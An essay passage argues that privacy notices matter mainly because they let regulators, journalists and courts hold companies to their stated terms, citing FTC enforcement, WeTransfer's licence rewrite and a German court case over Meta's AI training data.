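The best defence of privacy notices is that they commit companies to public statements that regulators, journalists and courts can compare with what the companies do. This benefit depends little on ordinary users. The FTC has been bringing cases over broken privacy promises for more than twenty years, and its 2024 warning about quiet changes to AI terms makes sense only because there are earlier terms to compare. A few attentive readers can be enough to get terms changed, as when photographers' complaints led WeTransfer to rewrite its licence.

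This defence doesn't make a notice any better as a way of getting consent. If the readers who matter are specialists, a notice should probably be longer and more exact than users would tolerate, with a separate short explanation for them. Scrutiny by specialists also gives a company a reason to write vaguely, since it is hard to show that a vague promise has been broken.

Meta's case in Schleswig-Holstein shows both the value and the limits of a privacy policy. The policy stated that Meta used information from partners to develop AI, but in court Meta said that it did not train its Llama models on this data because it was useless for training. Without the policy, the applicant would have had no basis for challenging that statement. But the judges read the policy as a list of data that Meta might process, so the contradiction did not harm Meta's case. They could not have read it that way if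 Meta had been required to state which kinds of data it actually trains on.
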